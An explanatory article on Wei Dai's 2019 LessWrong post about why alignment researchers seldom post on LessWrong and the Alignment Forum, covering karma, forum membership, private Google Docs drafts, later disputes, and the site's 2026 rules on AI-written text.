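# Wei Dai on why AI alignment researchers avoid posting on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

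## What Wei Dai noticed in 2019

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are linked websites where people publish and debate research on AI alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act in accordance with human values. LessWrong is the larger site, and its readers are interested in reasoning, philosophy and AI generally. The Alignment Forum is for alignment research, and in 2019 only approved members could post there directly. In May of that year Wei Dai, an independent researcher who had written on LessWrong for a decade, published a post called *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*. He reported that most of the alignment researchers he had recently met at a retreat wrote little or nothing on either site, and he listed what he suspected was keeping them away.

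The LessWrong team built the Alignment Forum to do the work that journals and conferences do in older fields, so it matters who comments there. In *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the team argues that a good forum, with immediate publication and readers who rate each other's work, is the most promising way for alignment research to develop its standards. If most researchers stay quiet there, only a minority of the field rates and criticizes the work.

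### Wei Dai and his four texts

Dai came to AI alignment from cryptography. In the 1990s he released Crypto++, a library of cryptographic software, and wrote often to cypherpunks, a mailing list on cryptography and privacy. In 1998 he proposed b-money, a digital currency that the bitcoin white paper later cited. In 2009 he introduced on LessWrong what became updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned which situation it was in. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists all of this work, along with hundreds of posts to mailing lists and forums but very few papers.

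That record explains his interest in why other people stay silent. Dai wrote in 2019 that his best ideas had come from taking part in mailing lists and forums. He also admitted he was somewhat embarrassed when people asked what he did as an "independent researcher", because he mostly commented on other people's posts. He had long been interested in how people behave on such sites. Rice's timeline includes the titles "How can we get more and better LW contrarians?" and "Reasons for someone to 'ignore' you", both from 2012.

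Rice gives dates for four texts by Dai on why researchers do or don't write in public. On 5 September 2017 Dai published *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review*, whose title is its thesis. On 11 January 2019 he asked *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?*, after seeing drafts there get many more comments than public posts did. The disincentives post followed on 10 May 2019. On 30 July 2019 he published *Forum participation as a research strategy*, which recommends commenting as a way of doing research. It opens with links to the 2017 post and the disincentives post, so he evidently saw the three as one line of thought.

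### How the two forums worked

LessWrong users write posts and comment on each other's. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Some votes count more than others, and one participant in the Google Docs thread described karma as a way to give trusted members more weight in a conversation without shutting newcomers out. Users also accumulate karma from what they write, so the score serves as a reputation as well as a way to sort the page. *LessWrong FAQ* encourages beginners to read for a while before they post or join a discussion.

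The Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018, a little over six months before Dai's complaint. It replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, had built and run. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) explains how LessWrong's developers connected the new forum to LessWrong. Every post or comment on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post or comment appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member of that forum promotes it. Each site has its own karma, and LessWrong readers see two scores, one that combines votes from both sites and one that counts only votes from Alignment Forum members.

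In 2019, an outsider who tried to comment on an Alignment Forum post got the message "Log in or go to LessWrong to submit your comment." Dai pointed out in the disincentives thread that the message did not even link to the same post on LessWrong. The outsider had to find that copy, comment on it, and hope that a member would notice the comment and promote it. According to Habryka, the system would suggest an outsider to the moderators as a possible member once members had promoted that person's writing often and given it a good deal of karma.

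The team estimated that the forum had about 50 to 100 members in 2021, the same range it had given at the launch. A doctoral student who worked on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) applied three times from 2020 on, heard nothing back, and complained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* (2021). A forum administrator replied that the team consulted the forms when it next decided whom to invite, and had never treated them as applications needing an answer. The administrator compared members to curators, because any member can promote other people's work, and added that most people with posts on the forum were not members. Promotion was patchy, and a few members did nearly all of it. From August 2021 the team let non-members submit work directly, and promised to decide within three days and explain any rejection in at least one sentence.

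The administrator also explained that the forum was closed because almost all the alignment researchers the team consulted before the launch rejected the idea of writing on an open forum, where they expected the quality to be low. So the Alignment Forum was already an attempt to draw reluctant researchers into public discussion, and Dai was describing how many of them still did not take part.

### The retreat and the list

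Dai had been at a research retreat with many alignment researchers, and "the vast majority" of them either did not post or comment on the two sites, or did so much less than he would have liked. He gave no head count and did not name the retreat. He also grouped people who never wrote with people who wrote less than he wanted, and his standard is demanding because he spends so much of his own time commenting on forums.

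A member of the LessWrong team suggested a simpler explanation in the thread, which was that these researchers might not think of LessWrong as a place for them, or might have visited once, seen a page of posts on unrelated subjects, and left. Dai replied that many of them knew of the sites and read at least some of the posts. Asked whether they regarded the two forums as the main place for discussing alignment, he guessed that they did, though he had not had much chance to talk about it. He knew of no other venue where the conversation might have gone, except a quiet private mailing list run by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, where the institute's own staff did most of the talking. He was therefore puzzled by researchers who read the sites but chose not to post. He saw the question of why some researchers did not read the sites much either as a separate problem,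 and said he had far less idea of the cause.

Wei Dai listed nine suspected disincentives, invited readers to name others, and added a tenth after publication. The grouping below is not his and is only for convenience.

| Area | What Dai suspected |
|---|---|
| Criticism and votes | Criticism that feels too harsh or is otherwise unpleasant; downvotes; fewer upvotes than one feels one deserves; the more adversarial character of public discussion, compared with private talk; the feeling of "losing" a debate when the other person gets more upvotes |
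| Lack of response | Too little engagement with what one has written; feeling ignored when someone stops replying |
| Effort and delay | Comments take more effort to write than conversation in person; replies arrive after a lag |
| Public record | The possibility of leaving a lasting record of having been wrong (the later addition) |

Half of the ten entries fall in the first row, and most of the list is about how it feels to write on a forum. Dai hardly considers whether a busy researcher might find the forums of little use. The list also omits the quality of other people's contributions, which the researchers consulted before the launch had given as their reason for avoiding open forums.

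Dai saw a difficulty in simply removing the disincentives, because some of them, such as downvotes and blunt criticism, discourage people from posting bad material. But a forum unpleasant enough to put off thick-skinned people who write poor posts will also put off some thin-skinned people who write good ones.

He still thought some changes were worth trying. The site could support live conversations between two people, who would then post the conversation as a single item, with each vote counting equally for both of them. That would deal with the lag, and neither person could score lower than the other. The site could also turn off downvotes on the Alignment Forum and show authors how often people read their posts, so that a lack of comments would not look like a lack of readers. Dai also mentioned his earlier proposal to let users answer a comment with a couple of clicks instead of silently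 dropping the exchange, and he asked established users to be less critical of new ones. None of these proposals addresses the last row of the table, since even a live conversation, once posted, leaves the same permanent record as a comment.

### The evidence behind the list

Dai had not asked anyone at the retreat why they didn't post, because there were other things to talk about. He called the list speculation from his own experience and "folk psychology", and suggested that the LessWrong team run a survey to find out more.

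Dai's own experience is hard to generalize from. He kept writing on the forums for ten years despite whatever discouragement he felt there, and he conceded in July that he might be "an extreme outlier" in how little effort commenting took him. The retreat was also an unusual sample, because researchers who get invited to retreats have the best alternative to a forum. One commenter, who worked more or less alone and wanted more discussion online, was not surprised that people who could talk face to face at retreats posted so little. A similar count among isolated researchers might have come out quite differently.

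The LessWrong team does not appear to have run the survey that Dai suggested. The closest thing it had done was a questionnaire for people invited to try the Alignment Forum before its launch, which 34 of them answered. Most questions were about what they wanted to read, but one asked whether the link with LessWrong would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The mean answer was 3.7 and the median 3, and only one person answered below 3. This is mild evidence that the link did not deter people from contributing, though the team had picked the respondents as likely users and they were predicting their own behaviour.

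The same 34 people predicted that together they would write about one post and three comments a day. By its third birthday, the forum had roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*, or about two posts and more than eight comments a day. The comparison is loose because several hundred people wrote those, but it does show that a forum can be busy while most of the people at a given retreat stay off it. Dai's complaint was therefore more about who was missing than about volume.

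Later surveys of alignment researchers had purposes other than finding out why people don't post. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* reports on a March 2022 survey about which software tools would speed up alignment research. About half of the respondents seemed to use the Alignment Forum as their main platform for communicating their research. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dai, because the organisers announced the survey in a post, which favours people who read such posts, and a researcher can publish finished work on a forum without joining discussions there. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, gathered answers from about 125 alignment researchers and described their subject as demographics, personality traits and opinions on alignment.

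Even a good 2019 survey would need repeating now, because employers have since become a bigger obstacle to posting. Around 2022, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish and post online. Changing the voting system would not help researchers whose communications departments won't let them post.

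The closest thing to the data Dai wanted is the comment thread under his own post, where a number of readers explained why they wrote so little. That sample also misses the researchers who never write at all, because everyone in it left at least one comment.

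## Criticism, votes and an audience with different assumptions

An example with invented numbers shows why criticism and downvotes are the imperfect filter that Dai described. Suppose one person on a forum writes poor posts, another writes good ones, and each gets a benefit of 10 from posting. Criticism and downvotes together produce some level of discouragement. Each writer feels that level multiplied by their own sensitivity, which is 1 for the poor writer and 3 for the good one, and leaves if the result exceeds 10.

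| Discouragement for poor posts | Discouragement for good posts | Cost to the poor writer | Cost to the good writer | Who stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Both |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | Only the poor writer |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 33 | Neither |
| 11 | 3 | 11 | 9 | Only the good writer |

If every post meets the same level of discouragement, no level drives out the poor writer while keeping the good one, because the good writer leaves once it passes 3⅓ and the poor writer stays until it passes 10. This result depends on the good writer being more sensitive to discouragement. Dai claimed only that sensitivity varies, and he did not estimate how many good writers a harsh forum loses.

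The last row of the table gives the desired outcome for a forum, which happens only if readers save their downvotes and harsh comments for poor posts. Several people who answered Dai thought readers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum were responding to something other than the quality of posts.

### Viewpoint X

The fullest answer came from Rohin Shah, who was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley. In the thread under *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, Shah wrote that most of the audience worked from assumptions about AI safety that he didn't really share. He first called these "the MIRI viewpoint", and then switched to "viewpoint X" to make clear that he had not defined it precisely. When Dai asked for a better picture, Shah listed five features:

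- a strong focus on extremely superintelligent AI systems;
- a strong focus on utility functions, which give every possible outcome a score for an agent to maximize;
- reasoning backwards from the goal, so that any idea must connect through a series of logical steps to a full solution to AI safety;
- exact precision in preference to robustness against errors, as if AI safety were a scientific problem and not an engineering one;
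- "security mindset", the habit from computer security of assuming that a system is unsafe and looking for the way it will fail.

Shah disagreed most with the emphasis on precision and on utility functions, and found the other three reasonable in moderation. But the five together could make for frustrating comments. If someone proposes a method that makes certain accidents rarer, commenters are likely to object that it wouldn't work against a much smarter system or lead to a complete solution, though the proposal never claimed it would.

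Dai asked whether Shah saw viewpoint X in the votes, in what people posted or in the replies he got, and Shah said all three. His main example was *Value Learning*, his three-chapter series of posts. The third chapter contained the view he wanted to get across, and he had written the first two to help people with viewpoint X see why anyone might hold his view. Readers gave the third chapter fewer upvotes than the second and most of the first. Shah also classed all of the last 20 or so posts on the Alignment Forum, excluding newsletters and a retrospective, as coming from viewpoint X. He could not really remember any comments that came from outside it.

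This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Readers tend to drop out of a long series, so a third chapter might get fewer votes whatever it argued. But dropout wouldn't explain why some posts in the first chapter, on what happens when a designer specifies an AI's goal wrongly, also did worse than the posts around them. Shah also sorted the 20 posts himself, using a category he had declined to define. Someone with viewpoint X might have sorted them differently.

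He also described a burden that votes don't reflect. If a critical comment came from someone who cared about exact precision and simple utility functions, he expected that he probably wouldn't find it useful but would feel obligated to reply anyway. Another commenter explained that authors feel this obligation because bystanders might otherwise assume they have no good answer. A third compared the experience to asking how a particular shade of green affects an object and having to argue with someone who thinks that green doesn't exist.

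Even so, Shah said that none of the five features strongly deterred him, and that the lack of people close to his own viewpoint put him off more. In the illustration's terms, the audience had reduced the benefit of posting more than it had increased the drawbacks. If the benefit falls from 10 to 5, the good writer leaves even in the last row of the table, where readers direct their criticism perfectly.

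Dai replied that many MIRI researchers seemed to have backed away from the demand that every idea connect to a full solution, or had said that they never made it. Shah agreed that their writing showed this, but did not know whether it had changed how they voted or commented. Dai also found it "scary" that almost nobody had a good idea how their current work connected to a full solution, and Shah agreed. So Shah was objecting to how people applied the question behind viewpoint X, not to the question itself.

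In his first reply to Shah, Dai had also asked about recruiting more researchers with other views. Shah thought this would help him personally but wasn't sure it was a good idea overall, because discussion between people with different views was already hard, and some machine learning researchers who cared about safety had looked at viewpoint X and chosen not to engage with it. He also didn't expect much from asking the existing audience to try harder. He thought they would probably get his view wrong at first, as people often do when they try to construct the best version of someone else's argument.

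Dai suggested a separate place for people who shared Shah's view to talk. Shah was already having such conversations outside the forums, many of them with colleagues at CHAI. Dai wanted them online so that he could follow them and so that students, independent researchers and people at other organisations could join. People outside CHAI therefore lost most from this arrangement, and they had no say in it. In the end Dai encouraged Shah to keep posting even if nobody engaged usefully, and not to feel obliged to answer every critic. Shah planned to keep posting, but said that not feeling obliged was hard in practice.

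### Objections to karma and membership

Another respondent, who mostly stayed out of discussions on the site, objected to the karma system itself. They first complained that karma influences a writer's intuitive motivations and research taste, meaning their sense of which problems are worth working on. They did not think the average taste on LessWrong was especially good and did not want to drift towards it. They also thought the field gained more from another person exploring alignment independently than from one guided by what was popular on LessWrong.

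The illustration omits this effect because writers in it either stay or leave. A writer can also stay and gradually change subject. If Shah was right about the votes, an author who wanted more of them would write less like Shah's third chapter and more like his second. The forum would still look as busy as before.

The same respondent disliked how the Alignment Forum marked its members. Approved members had a badge and a separate karma score, which signalled that they were the official experts, and people find it hard not to care about such status. After going through the member list, the respondent thought it represented viewpoint X much better than it did alignment research as a whole. This gives Shah's impression some support, though it again rests on one reader's sorting. The respondent also worried that cash prizes, which LessWrong was attaching to some questions, would erode the habit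 of sharing ideas freely. They compared the LessWrong team's whole approach to "herding elephants with small electric jolts", where the elephants are people's instincts about status and the jolts are downvotes.

A later commenter complained that readers used votes as "boos" and "yays" rather than to show whether something was worth engaging with. Votes were the main feedback on LessWrong, so an author whose post scored badly could not tell whether readers found it careless or just disagreed with it. The commenter wanted voters to have to give something up to vote, but admitted this might reduce participation. If the complaint is right, downvotes are a poor way to reach the last row of the table, because a careful post with an unpopular conclusion can get as many as a careless one. Being less sensitive to criticism would then not help much either, since in the illustration even a writer with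 a sensitivity of 1 leaves at a level of 11.

### Hadfield-Menell's complaint

Much later, another researcher, the AI safety academic Dylan Hadfield-Menell, made a similar complaint publicly. He wrote on Twitter that the LessWrong community seemed "intentionally designed" to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this in a long and increasingly heated exchange.

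Hadfield-Menell's first example was an unnamed economist who had published a paper on alignment and then posted about it on LessWrong. The paper showed what followed from certain assumptions. According to Hadfield-Menell, the commenters attacked the assumptions and nobody engaged with the reasoning, and as far as he could tell the economist never considered alignment again. Habryka guessed that the story was misleading, because he thought LessWrong users were unusually good at telling "if X then Y" from "X and Y". No one could settle the disagreement because there was no link.

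In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and several co-authors introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a mathematical model in which a robot tries to serve a human's goals without knowing exactly what they are. He meant it as a precise language for describing a class of alignment problems, but said the LessWrong users he met treated it as a proposed solution and attacked it for failing to be one. He guessed that at least four out of five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with LessWrong would have a similar experience.

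Habryka replied that LessWrong users had discussed CIRL in more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments, and that he had personally spent over 50 hours on it. He thought people were answering Stuart Russell, a much better-known co-author who had promoted the idea to the public in far stronger terms. He also searched LessWrong for comments by Hadfield-Menell on the subject and found none. Hadfield-Menell confirmed that he had never posted there. He said he had spent many hours explaining the idea to LessWrong users at conferences and workshops, and saw no reason to do so again on the site.

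Lawrence Chan, another researcher who had been at CHAI, partly agreed with both. He accepted that Russell had framed the idea differently and that Hadfield-Menell had not tried to explain himself on LessWrong. But he thought LessWrong's extensive discussion of CIRL had not been very good or charitable, and guessed that the typical commenter had not read the paper, or had heard it criticized first. Chan added that academic reviewers often made the same mistake, as did some people at CHAI. He and Habryka each guessed that spending 20 to 30 hours on an explanatory post might have helped considerably.

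Habryka's figures measure how much attention CIRL got, while Hadfield-Menell was complaining that people misunderstood it, so both could be right. Hadfield-Menell never used LessWrong's comment sections, so his case is weak evidence about them. It does show that a researcher can decide against a forum after meeting its users somewhere else, a reason that is not on Dai's list. Such researchers leave no trace on the site. The case is also less independent of Shah's than it looks, because both men came from CHAI and may have differed from the LessWrong audience in the same ways.

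Hadfield-Menell told one critic of his work that he didn't think they were "a serious person". Habryka said he was not there to make Hadfield-Menell feel welcome. Hadfield-Menell took this to mean that Habryka had conceded his original point, and left the exchange. Habryka denied conceding it.

### Would Dai's remedies help?

Dai's proposal to turn off downvotes made more sense on the Alignment Forum than it would have on LessWrong, because the forum's membership requirement already kept out most poor writers. But it would not have helped Shah much. His third chapter got too few upvotes, and readers can withhold those without downvoting. Read counts would not have helped him much either, because he wanted readers who shared some of his assumptions, and a count doesn't show whether they do.

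The button for ending a discussion came closer to addressing his problem. Dai had proposed it in 2009 because many discussions on LessWrong stopped and only the person who had stopped replying knew why. Suppose Ann comments, Ben disagrees, and Ann doesn't want to continue. With a couple of clicks, she could mark Ben's reply to show that she agreed, needed to think more, had already addressed the point, or disagreed but didn't want to explain why. Dai also wanted a norm that every comment with a contrary argument would get either an answer or such a mark, with common-sense exceptions. He offered to program the feature himself.

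One user objected that settling on a definite reason would take more effort than the clicks, because they often stopped replying out of a vague sense that the discussion wasn't worth more time. They suggested that people should only have to give a reason when somebody asked for one. This objection applies less to Shah, who already knew why he didn't want to answer certain critics. His difficulty was with the onlookers, and a mark showing that he disagreed but would not explain might not have satisfied them.

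LessWrong built something similar in 2023, when it let users attach small labelled icons, called reactions, to comments. The team tested them on selected posts and then turned them on for all posts, but still called them an experiment. One icon means "Not planning to respond", and a team member said Dai was among those who had asked for it. Another, "I already addressed this", is nearly identical to an option on his 2009 list. "Not planning to respond" avoids the objection about effort because users don't have to give a reason, but readers therefore learn less from it than Dai had hoped. Some users found it rude. One compared these icons to texting "ok" in reply to a long message. Another user thought a structured goodbye was better than leaving silently.

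The reactions probably did more to address the complaint about boos and yays. They show who left them, and many have a specific meaning, such as that an argument is invalid. By then LessWrong also had a separate agreement score, so readers could disagree with a comment and still upvote it as worth reading. Neither feature gives someone like Shah more colleagues to talk to.

Dai's request to be less critical of new users has become much harder to grant. At one point before 2026, a LessWrong moderator reported that the team had about 30 new users to process each morning, and thought it rejected more than half of them for submitting poor AI-written text. Ruby, a member of the team, ran samples of LessWrong posts through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text (*I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, 2026). It flagged 74% of new users' submissions from 2026 and 6% of established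 users' posts, up from 16% and 3% in 2024. Researchers posting for the first time now go through the same review as other new users, and a team that expects most first submissions to be machine-written can't easily give each newcomer a warm welcome.

### AI-written posts and hired influencers

Dai anticipated a version of this at the end of his 2019 post, where he asked whether LessWrong was preparing for "automated opinion influencers", meaning AI systems that anyone could hire to scan forums and write posts or replies that shift readers' beliefs or values in a chosen direction. He thought even crude ones could make public forums much worse to take part in.

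LessWrong announced its current rules on AI-written text in March 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must put text that an AI wrote or substantially edited into a block labelled with the model's name. If the AI detector Pangram scores the rest of a post above a threshold, the site automatically rejects the post, even if the author is an established user. The team's reason is that readers want to engage with the mind behind the words, and an author who didn't write a sentence may be unable to say why they believe it. Ruby ran 1,226 passages written before 2020 through Pangram and it flagged none of them, so false positives seem to be rare. The test didn't measure how much AI-written text Pangram misses.

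The rules on labelling AI-written text give some researchers a new reason not to post. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, often dictates a draft, has an AI model rewrite it in his own style, and then edits the result. He objected that readers would dismiss a labelled post as worthless. If the rules had required him to label several of his popular posts, he said, he would have either broken them or published the posts on a personal blog. Habryka replied that light editing of dictated text needs no label and that Nanda's posts were fine.

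The rules also address who wrote the text, whereas Dai was worried about who was paying for it and why. They explicitly allow a person to develop arguments with an AI and then write them up unaided, so a hired influencer could comply by having a person write the text.

It is unclear how well such influencers would work. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviews studies in which AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did, but finds no evidence of the same effect outside studies. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary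 chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

The researchers find this reassuring, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. It is less reassuring for a forum like LessWrong, where people come to read others arguing openly. An influencer there could argue its case openly and would only need to hide who had hired it. The experiment also provides little evidence about Dai's other concern, that automated posts would make a forum worse to take part in. The moderators' morning queue is better evidence on that question.

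## Effort, privacy and private Google Docs

Some researchers who almost never wrote on the forums said a lot in private. In January 2019, four months before he listed his disincentives, Dai described being invited to comment on draft articles about AI safety in Google Docs. The drafts quickly attracted long discussions, often with about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Some comments only corrected typos, but there was still a lot of substantial argument.

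Dai thought much of the discussion in private Google Docs was going to waste. If a writer disagreed with a comment or had no room for it, the argument never reached the final article, and nobody outside the document saw it. He asked why people were so willing to comment in these documents, whether the same drafts would get as much discussion in public, and how to save the arguments. He much preferred to comment in public and had trouble understanding people who preferred the opposite.

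### Why people comment in private documents

Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, gave the longest answer, in two parts. The first was about privacy and filtering. People who represent an organisation or know something confidential can't speak freely in public, but Raemon thought that for many documents secrecy mattered less than a general sense of safety. Someone who makes a casual remark in public may hear from critics who miss the point or want to humble them. The person who made the remark then has to argue about something other than their main idea, or stay silent and seem to be ignoring a critic. In a Google Doc, the author can invite only people who want the same kind of conversation.

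Another participant explained why this is hard to reproduce in front of a large audience. More collaborative conversation requires more trust, and a discussion usually settles near the most collaborative style that every pair of participants has enough trust for. On this account, a few wary pairs can make the whole discussion more guarded, and the number of pairs grows from 10 among five people to 1,225 among 50.

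The second part of Raemon's answer was that Google Docs is a better tool. Each comment sits beside the line it refers to, and commenters can suggest new wording in the text. The author revises while the discussion continues. On a blog, the author has to set aside time to turn the comments into a second draft, and then wait to hear whether the new draft answers them.

Other respondents mentioned the invitation, which makes people feel specifically asked for their help. Both sides then assume that a critical comment is meant to be useful. Several also valued being able to make mistakes without leaving a public record, and one guessed that the absence of karma helped.

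The invitation to comment probably matters more than Google Docs' tools. One respondent pointed out that people were circulating drafts privately long before Google Docs existed. Another had left mark-up comments on other people's posts and felt that authors received them badly. Raemon's explanation was that those authors hadn't planned to opt in to that kind of feedback, whereas someone who shares a draft already expects to revise it. A commenter in the later thread, *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, said that people who post finished songs on music forums get few comments, while people who ask for help get more. Sharing a draft is likewise a way of asking for help, which a published post may not seem to do.

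### The cost of polish

One respondent in the Google Docs thread estimated that polishing a comment took three to five times longer than writing it roughly, and said the extra work often removed their motivation to comment at all. In a document shared with people who knew them, they could write that AIs might do some complicated sequence of things without anyone thinking they were strangely confident about the future. In public, they felt a strong urge to qualify every such statement.

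The estimate would explain a good part of the gap that Dai noticed. If a rough comment takes 10 minutes and a polished public one takes 30 to 50, someone with an hour can write six comments in a private document but only one or two in public. Polish alone would then produce three to five times as many private comments, leaving a factor of two or three for other causes. Both figures are rough, because the estimate was one person's guess about their own habits and Dai's count included typo corrections.

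People in the disincentives thread described the same problem. One thought that talking in person was more valuable per minute than writing comments. Writing comments quickly might have closed the gap, but this person expected quick comments to contain errors that would make their writers look bad. People excuse such errors in a short conversation because there is no time to be careful. Another person in the thread felt that readers judged posts against the work of the site's best-known essayists, not by the standards of an informal research conversation.

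Rohin Shah, who described viewpoint X in the same thread, had a more extreme example. He and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, had been using comments to discuss impact measures, which penalize an AI for changing the world too much. They then switched to private online messaging. Shah estimated that they reached their eventual level of shared understanding about five times faster than if they had kept writing long comments.

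Someone asked Shah which of four features had made the difference: privacy, the chat format with its small text box, the absence of other people, or replies in real time. He said the real-time replies mattered most, privacy and the format mattered somewhat, and the absence of other people didn't matter at all. People expect a forum comment to go into some depth and justify its claims. In the chat, Shah simply asserted things that only Turner had to understand, and explained only the ones they disagreed about.

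That suggests why the chat saved so much time. Someone writing for the public has to guess which steps readers will question and defend all of them, but in a live chat they find out within seconds which ones need defending. It also explains why the chat would have been of little use to anyone else. Shah called it uniquely bad for bringing new people into the subject, and wasn't sure he would understand it if he reread it two months later.

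One commenter in that thread suspected that forums select for people who prefer writing to talking. The commenter found it easier to write about a technical subject than to talk about it, and noticed that many of the people explaining their silence had the opposite preference. This can't fully explain the researchers' absence, because the people in Dai's Google Docs were writing too. They seem to have disliked writing carefully for strangers more than writing itself.

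Another commenter agreed that talking was much easier, but warned that confused people can be very convincing in conversation, even to themselves, and that this is a lot harder in writing. If Shah and Turner had spent some of the time they saved on careful writing, they might have found a mistake.

### A defence of private drafts

One respondent thought the existing arrangement was good. As an author, this person usually knew who would give the most useful criticism, and expected feedback to be worse on average if they asked everyone. Sending someone a draft also implied a promise to take their criticism seriously, which an author can't make to every commenter on a public post. And if the draft contained an embarrassing mistake, someone would catch it before it became public.

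The respondent argued that this division of labour was also good for the field. A small group improves early work while little is at stake, and the author publishes it later, when they are willing to risk their reputation on the result. If the chosen critics all shared a blind spot, readers can then object in public. The respondent favoured fairly combative public discussion because both sides would have their arguments in good order. In response to the concern that comments would be wasted, the respondent said critics could adapt the arguments they cared about and post them publicly, and could stop giving feedback if authors kept ignoring it.

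The respondent admitted that some people who would benefit from such a network, or improve it, might never get in. To address this, the respondent proposed that members watch for good public comments by outsiders. For example, if Alice sees Bob make good remarks on a forum, she may send him her next draft.

Someone replied that this underestimated the problem, because in practice people don't repost their private comments and generally don't look for promising outsiders either. Neither side had figures, but the incentives make the reply more plausible. To repost an argument, the critic has to polish it for strangers, which is the work they avoided by commenting privately, and other people get most of the benefit. Alice also has little reason to search the forums for new critics when the ones she has are good enough.

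Dai found commenting in Google Docs less fun than commenting in public. It also made him more anxious, because authors might stop inviting him if he made a poor comment or just failed to make a good one. He would then miss many good arguments, and sometimes entire articles, because authors often published their drafts much later or never. He had got access to a couple of important drafts only because he found out about them by accident and asked. He also felt he had to make a good first impression on people he had never talked to because they didn't take part in public forums.

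Someone who posts a bad comment on a forum may lose some karma and leave a permanent record, but can still read everything. In a private network, outsiders don't see the mistake, but the person who made it may lose access to the next discussion. People with secure places in the network have little reason to fear this, which may be why Dai's view surprised some of them.

Raemon called Dai's account "a significant update". He had previously treated such anxiety as an edge case, but now thought it was probably common, although he had met only one other person who described it. Another commenter had felt the same, but not strongly or often. Raemon concluded that private documents might feel safer to their authors than to the people commenting on them. He still thought choosing the participants improved the conversation. One suggested remedy was to let commenters hide their names from each other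 or show their comments only to the author, but the second option would let even fewer people read the arguments.

### Ideas that may be too dangerous to publish

A separate argument for privacy is that some research might do harm if more people knew about it. A later LessWrong post argued that almost all ideas about AI should stay among trusted alignment researchers. Its author saw alignment as a race against the people making AI more capable, who are more numerous and have more money. An idea that helps both groups could therefore make things worse. On this view, researchers should publish only what helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and the author thought almost nothing passes this test.

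The author conceded that alignment researchers would find it harder to succeed without talking publicly, but thought the benefits of not doing so would outweigh the losses. When asked where else people should share their research, the author said no suitable private infrastructure existed and suggested they keep their ideas to themselves.

Critics thought this overestimated how useful a stray idea is. One argued that it is very hard to think of anything that makes AI much more capable, and nearly as hard to get other researchers to try it, because they are busy with their own ideas. This critic thought the value lies in knowing which ideas work, which takes experiments, and that fear of saying anything, and especially fear of thinking about it, had already harmed discussion of alignment. Another commenter largely agreed but made an exception for specific, tested improvements, such as a trick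 that makes training cheaper.

The exception for dangerous results is sensible, but it covers very little of what Dai was asking about. He was describing drafts of articles, and he thought authors left out comments because they disagreed with them or wanted to save space. Danger doesn't explain why an ordinary objection to an ordinary argument should stay in a private document.

### Turning private discussion into public text

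Dai and his respondents proposed several ways to get the speed and comfort of private discussion without losing what people said. LessWrong already let authors share drafts in 2019, and Dai asked whether anyone was using the feature. In 2022 the LessWrong team released an editor much more like Google Docs, with shared editing, suggested changes and comments on specific lines. The team listed four drawbacks of drafting in Google Docs and then copying the text to LessWrong, and the new editor dealt with three of them. The fourth was that valuable comments never reached the public. The new editor couldn't publish the comments on a draft either, though the team said it would look into this.

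LessWrong has since replaced that editor. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* describes automatic saving as people type and a way for AI models to comment and suggest edits on a draft alongside human readers. It does not mention a way to publish the comments. In 2019, Raemon said this was the main thing missing from Google Docs. He wanted to publish both the finished article and the discussion behind it with a single click.

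Such a button would be useful, but it might make the comments less candid. People write freely in drafts partly because they expect only a few readers, and they would start polishing their comments if they knew the author might publish them. Otherwise, the author would have to ask each of them for permission afterwards, and some would refuse or want to rewrite their comments.

Posting chat transcripts has the same difficulty. Dai regretted that researchers seldom posted their private chats, because readers could have followed the reasoning, asked questions and spotted errors that both people were making. Participants can publish their chats when they intend to from the start. In 2021 MIRI held a series of conversations about central disagreements over AI, mostly on Discord, and published them on LessWrong. *[New LW Feature] "Debates"*, an April Fools' post by the LessWrong team, describes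 how laborious it was to fit these conversations into the site's editor.

Another proposal was to hire someone to take notes on researchers' conversations. If anything later looked foolish, the researchers could blame the note-taker. Someone replied that this was probably a decent solution, but that they had heard the objection that anyone who understood the subject well enough to summarize it would soon have more important work to do. The proposer saw that as an advantage, because the job would train new researchers. AI models can now do much of a note-taker's work, which weakens the objection. The participants would still have to check the summary and agree to publish it, and LessWrong would require them to label the AI-written text.

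Shah wrote a distillation of his chat with Turner, a short public account of what they had worked out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of them spent one hour chatting where comments would have taken five. Even if the distillation took three hours to write, they saved five hours between them, and readers got a clearer text than the comment thread would have been. But one person has to do that writing, mainly for the benefit of others, and can easily skip it.

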